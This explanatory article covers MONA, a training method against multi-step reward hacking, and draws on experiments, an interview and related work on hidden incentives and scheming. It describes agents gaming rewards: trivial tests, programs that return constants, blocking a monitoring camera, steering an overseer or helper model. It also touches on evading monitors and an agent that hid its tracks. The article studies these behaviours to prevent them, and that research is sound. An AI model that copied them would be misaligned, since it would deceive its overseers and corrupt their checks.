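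Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also reinforced how the model had written the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, each test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later the agent settled on programs that always returned a constant. Its measured reward rose while the quality of its programs, judged by separate tests, fell. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, and this held across ten runs of each method.

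The weights in the reward show why. The grade for the tests counted one-tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose trivial tests lower the grade from 0.9 to 0.7 but raise the share of tests passed from 0.6 to 1. The ordinary agent loses 0.02 and gains 0.4. In the step where it writes the tests, the MONA agent loses the same 0.02 and gains nothing.

This explanation depends on the grader preferring good tests at least slightly. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan points out that a trivial test can be correct. A grader that checked only correctness would give it full marks, so MONA would not discourage it. Lindner agrees that the grader probably favoured varied tests without being instructed to. He considers this realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The team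 didn't try a grader that checked only correctness, so it is unknown how much the result depends on this preference.

The set-up was also artificial because Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training also led to a multi-step exploit that MONA avoided.

### A blocked camera and a longer horizon

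The team could vary the horizon itself in Camera Dropbox, a simulated 4×4 grid where an agent can push two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in undetected, and then pushing in the first.

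Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast on the values of a policy that always delivers a single box. Such a policy wouldn't take advantage of a blocked camera, so blocking the camera doesn't raise the forecast.

The agent then optimised over M steps, counting the real rewards on those steps and using the overseer's forecast for everything after them. This is like an n-step return, except that the estimate at the end comes from the overseer rather than the learner. The cut-off is sharper than a discount because real rewards beyond it are ignored.

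With a perfect forecast and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the exploit took few steps and eventually from all of them. When blocking the camera required two or three boxes instead of one, the agent still behaved as intended at longer horizons.

The team also added random noise to the forecast. With a short horizon, the agent then often failed at the task, and it needed a longer horizon to make up for the overseer's mistakes. Some horizons were still long enough to solve the task but too short to find the exploit. Lindner gives 5 to 15 steps as an example. This range narrowed as the noise increased, because the agent needed more steps to solve the task while the exploit stayed as far away as before.

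Random noise is a mild kind of error, as Filan and Lindner both note. Human overseers make systematic mistakes, and a mistake that favoured blocking the camera would do much more damage than noise of the same size. In a real task, a designer also wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so it would be hard to tell where the safe range ends.

A further test checked whether MONA removes the incentive to use the exploit or only keeps an agent from stumbling on it. Training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA must also have removed the incentive.

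Short-horizon training doesn't guarantee safety. As in the hazard fork, a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In an example by Farquhar and colleagues, one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and another brings −1, 10 and −100. Only an agent that looks exactly two steps ahead takes the second, worse path. A short-horizon agent can also set up a long exploit by accident if the set-up pays off immediately. Farquhar and colleagues looked for assumptions that would rule this out but found none they were happy with.

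### When the overseer has to learn

The forecast in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task, and designers don't have such a policy for tasks worth automating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced that forecast with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a step was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of the exploit. The difference between the two estimates served as approval.

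| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecast | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned forecast (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team had released, so they aren't an independent replication. The third row is a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the other two. Its agent failed at the task nearly nine times out of ten, so, as Heath says, it had little chance to find an exploit. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the exploit back.

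The classifiers also learned from examples in which the exploit was labelled as an exploit. MONA is meant to prevent exploits that nobody has recognised, so even a successful run with these classifiers would not test that harder case.

### Exploits within one step, and forecasts that know too much

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming task, an agent could write sensible tests and then a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This happened in some runs, and the length penalty was meant to discourage it. Flattering a user in a single reply is another example. The control-incentive result implies that a MONA agent has a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval, if it can do so with its current action.

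How much this matters depends on how long a step is. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For example, the overseer might judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. Training chatbots on human ratings of single replies already works roughly like MONA, so the proposal mostly concerns agents that act over many steps. Shorter steps leave less room for exploits, but the overseer has to make more forecasts, each after seeing less of the work.

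The second weakness lies in the forecast. As in Pitis's formula for fitting rewards to a chosen γ, one can work back from any approval function M to a reward,

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γE[maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)]

whose optimal Q-function is M. One-step training on M therefore has the same best policy as long-horizon training on R. A horizon of one step doesn't make the best policy short-sighted. The protection comes from what the forecast leaves out, and it disappears if the overseer calculates approval from what really happens.

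In one of their language-model tasks, Farquhar and colleagues let a second model, which wasn't learning, finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the final reward as approval. The agent learned to steer the second model, and the multi-step exploit returned. In the extreme case, where an overseer plays out every action in the real environment and scores the result, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

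They consider it safest for the overseer to ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent does next. A prediction market would allow more ambitious plans, but traders who noticed an exploit coming might bid up the forecast without saying why.

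Filan put a related argument to Lindner, which the researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the finished book would contain pro-AI propaganda that persuades the overseer, imagining the book might persuade them too. The overseer would then approve the first paragraph, and training would reinforce a plan to manipulate them.

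Lindner accepts that such a policy could score as well as possible under MONA. He replies that training is unlikely to find it, because each small step towards it would have to look better to the overseer than honest work. Filan says this could happen when the overseer can predict a good result but can't see how it comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the exploit gives no credit for it, and one who understands it disapproves. In one of Filan's examples, an agent sets up a company, and the overseer can tell that the company will make money but not that it will do so by doing something wrong.

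Lindner thinks this middle case is rare when a person simply thinks a plan through, though he grants that a prediction market could produce it. That seems right for simple plans. But a designer who wants a more capable agent needs better forecasts, and forecasts of results tend to improve before anyone can explain them, so competition pushes designers towards the middle case.

### Good strategies that nobody foresees

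The overseer's limits also reduce performance. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is less of a problem for MONA than its authors think. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are a better example, because people saw their point only after following the play for about ten moves. Even ten moves is short compared with a game of around 200. Filan proposes training a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur's judgement as the forecast,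 and measuring how much stronger the program becomes than the amateur.

The result would be informative because the theory implies only that the agent will be at least as good as the overseer and leaves open how much better. Lindner expects the gap to be large in work like research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it. He doesn't claim that MONA can match the best results of ordinary training with a correct reward.

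### Long-term incentives at γ = 0

Setting γ to 0 in the learning algorithm doesn't always make the whole training process short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
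|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return when γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time. In this test, cooperation stands for any investment in the future that the designer doesn't want, so an agent passes by defecting.

A plain policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations. Each learner still used γ = 0, but population-based training compared their latest rewards. Since a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, it kept copying cooperators.

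This happened even when the outer loop made its comparison after every step, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. The outer loop therefore rewards habitual cooperation without calculating future consequences.

Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs without any outer loop, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly sees the reward for defecting after a defection (−0.5) and the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0), so cooperating can look as good as defecting or better.

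As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made the system more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

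MONA would face the same problem if developers chose between trained models by their long-term results. Suppose a company trains ten agents with one-step approval and keeps the one that earned the most over three months. If one of the ten manipulates customers in a way that pays off slowly, the company is more likely to keep that one. Picking one model out of ten is far weaker selection than training on three months of rewards, but population-based training shows that the effect can build up when developers copy the winner and repeat the process many times.

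### Goals that outlast the episode

These arguments concern what training rewards, so they leave open what the trained model wants, if it wants anything. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, so short-horizon training can produce far-sighted behaviour. A MONA agent may even need to think about the distant future to work out which actions the overseer will approve of.

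Short-horizon training may not stop a model from pursuing long-term goals it acquired elsewhere. Ngo's 2020 argument included this point, and Farquhar and colleagues accept it. They write that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step exploits, but that a model could still pursue them because of a "character" it acquired in some other way. For example, it might pick up long-term goals from human writing before any reinforcement learning begins.

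Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the most worrying version of this failure, in which a model has "beyond-episode goals", meaning goals about what happens after the period over which training rewards it. If such a model understands its situation, it may behave well in training so that developers leave its goals unchanged and eventually deploy it. Its actions would then earn the same approval as an honest model's, so one-step training would not favor either model.

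Shortening the horizon could still help indirectly. If training never rewards long plans made in the real world, the model gets less practice at plans the overseer can't follow, and nothing in its rewards favours long-term goals over short-term ones. But this is a guess about how networks generalise, and neither the coding task nor the grid world tested it. Lindner agrees with Filan that MONA mostly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, not bad goals that a model has from the start.

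### When the authors would use it

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking did serious harm, so giving up performance wasn't worthwhile. Their first advice was to monitor agents more closely.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" expects monitoring to stop working as agents improve, particularly if developers also train against the monitor. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it can learn to avoid either the behaviour or getting caught. The paper compares this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent has less reason to learn evasion over several steps, because disguising an action doesn't make it look more useful to the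 overseer. The paper therefore favours using MONA earlier where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

There is still little evidence that this trade-off is worthwhile. The MONA team started with more realistic tasks, but the language models of the time explored too poorly for multi-step training to work. The team also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried collusion but never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The published results therefore show that MONA works when ordinary training reliably finds an exploit, but they do not measure how often that happens in practice.

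It is also uncertain whether one-step training saves resources overall. It can need less data, since the agent finds good first steps sooner and then explores from there. But Lindner expects producing good forecasts to take a lot of resources, probably more than the simpler training saves.

Agents have become far more capable since 2025. The agent in the GitHub case hid its tracks, and such behaviour makes monitoring unreliable. People found out, so that case alone doesn't meet the stated condition for switching to MONA, but it is now less safe to assume that developers will notice the next such case in time.
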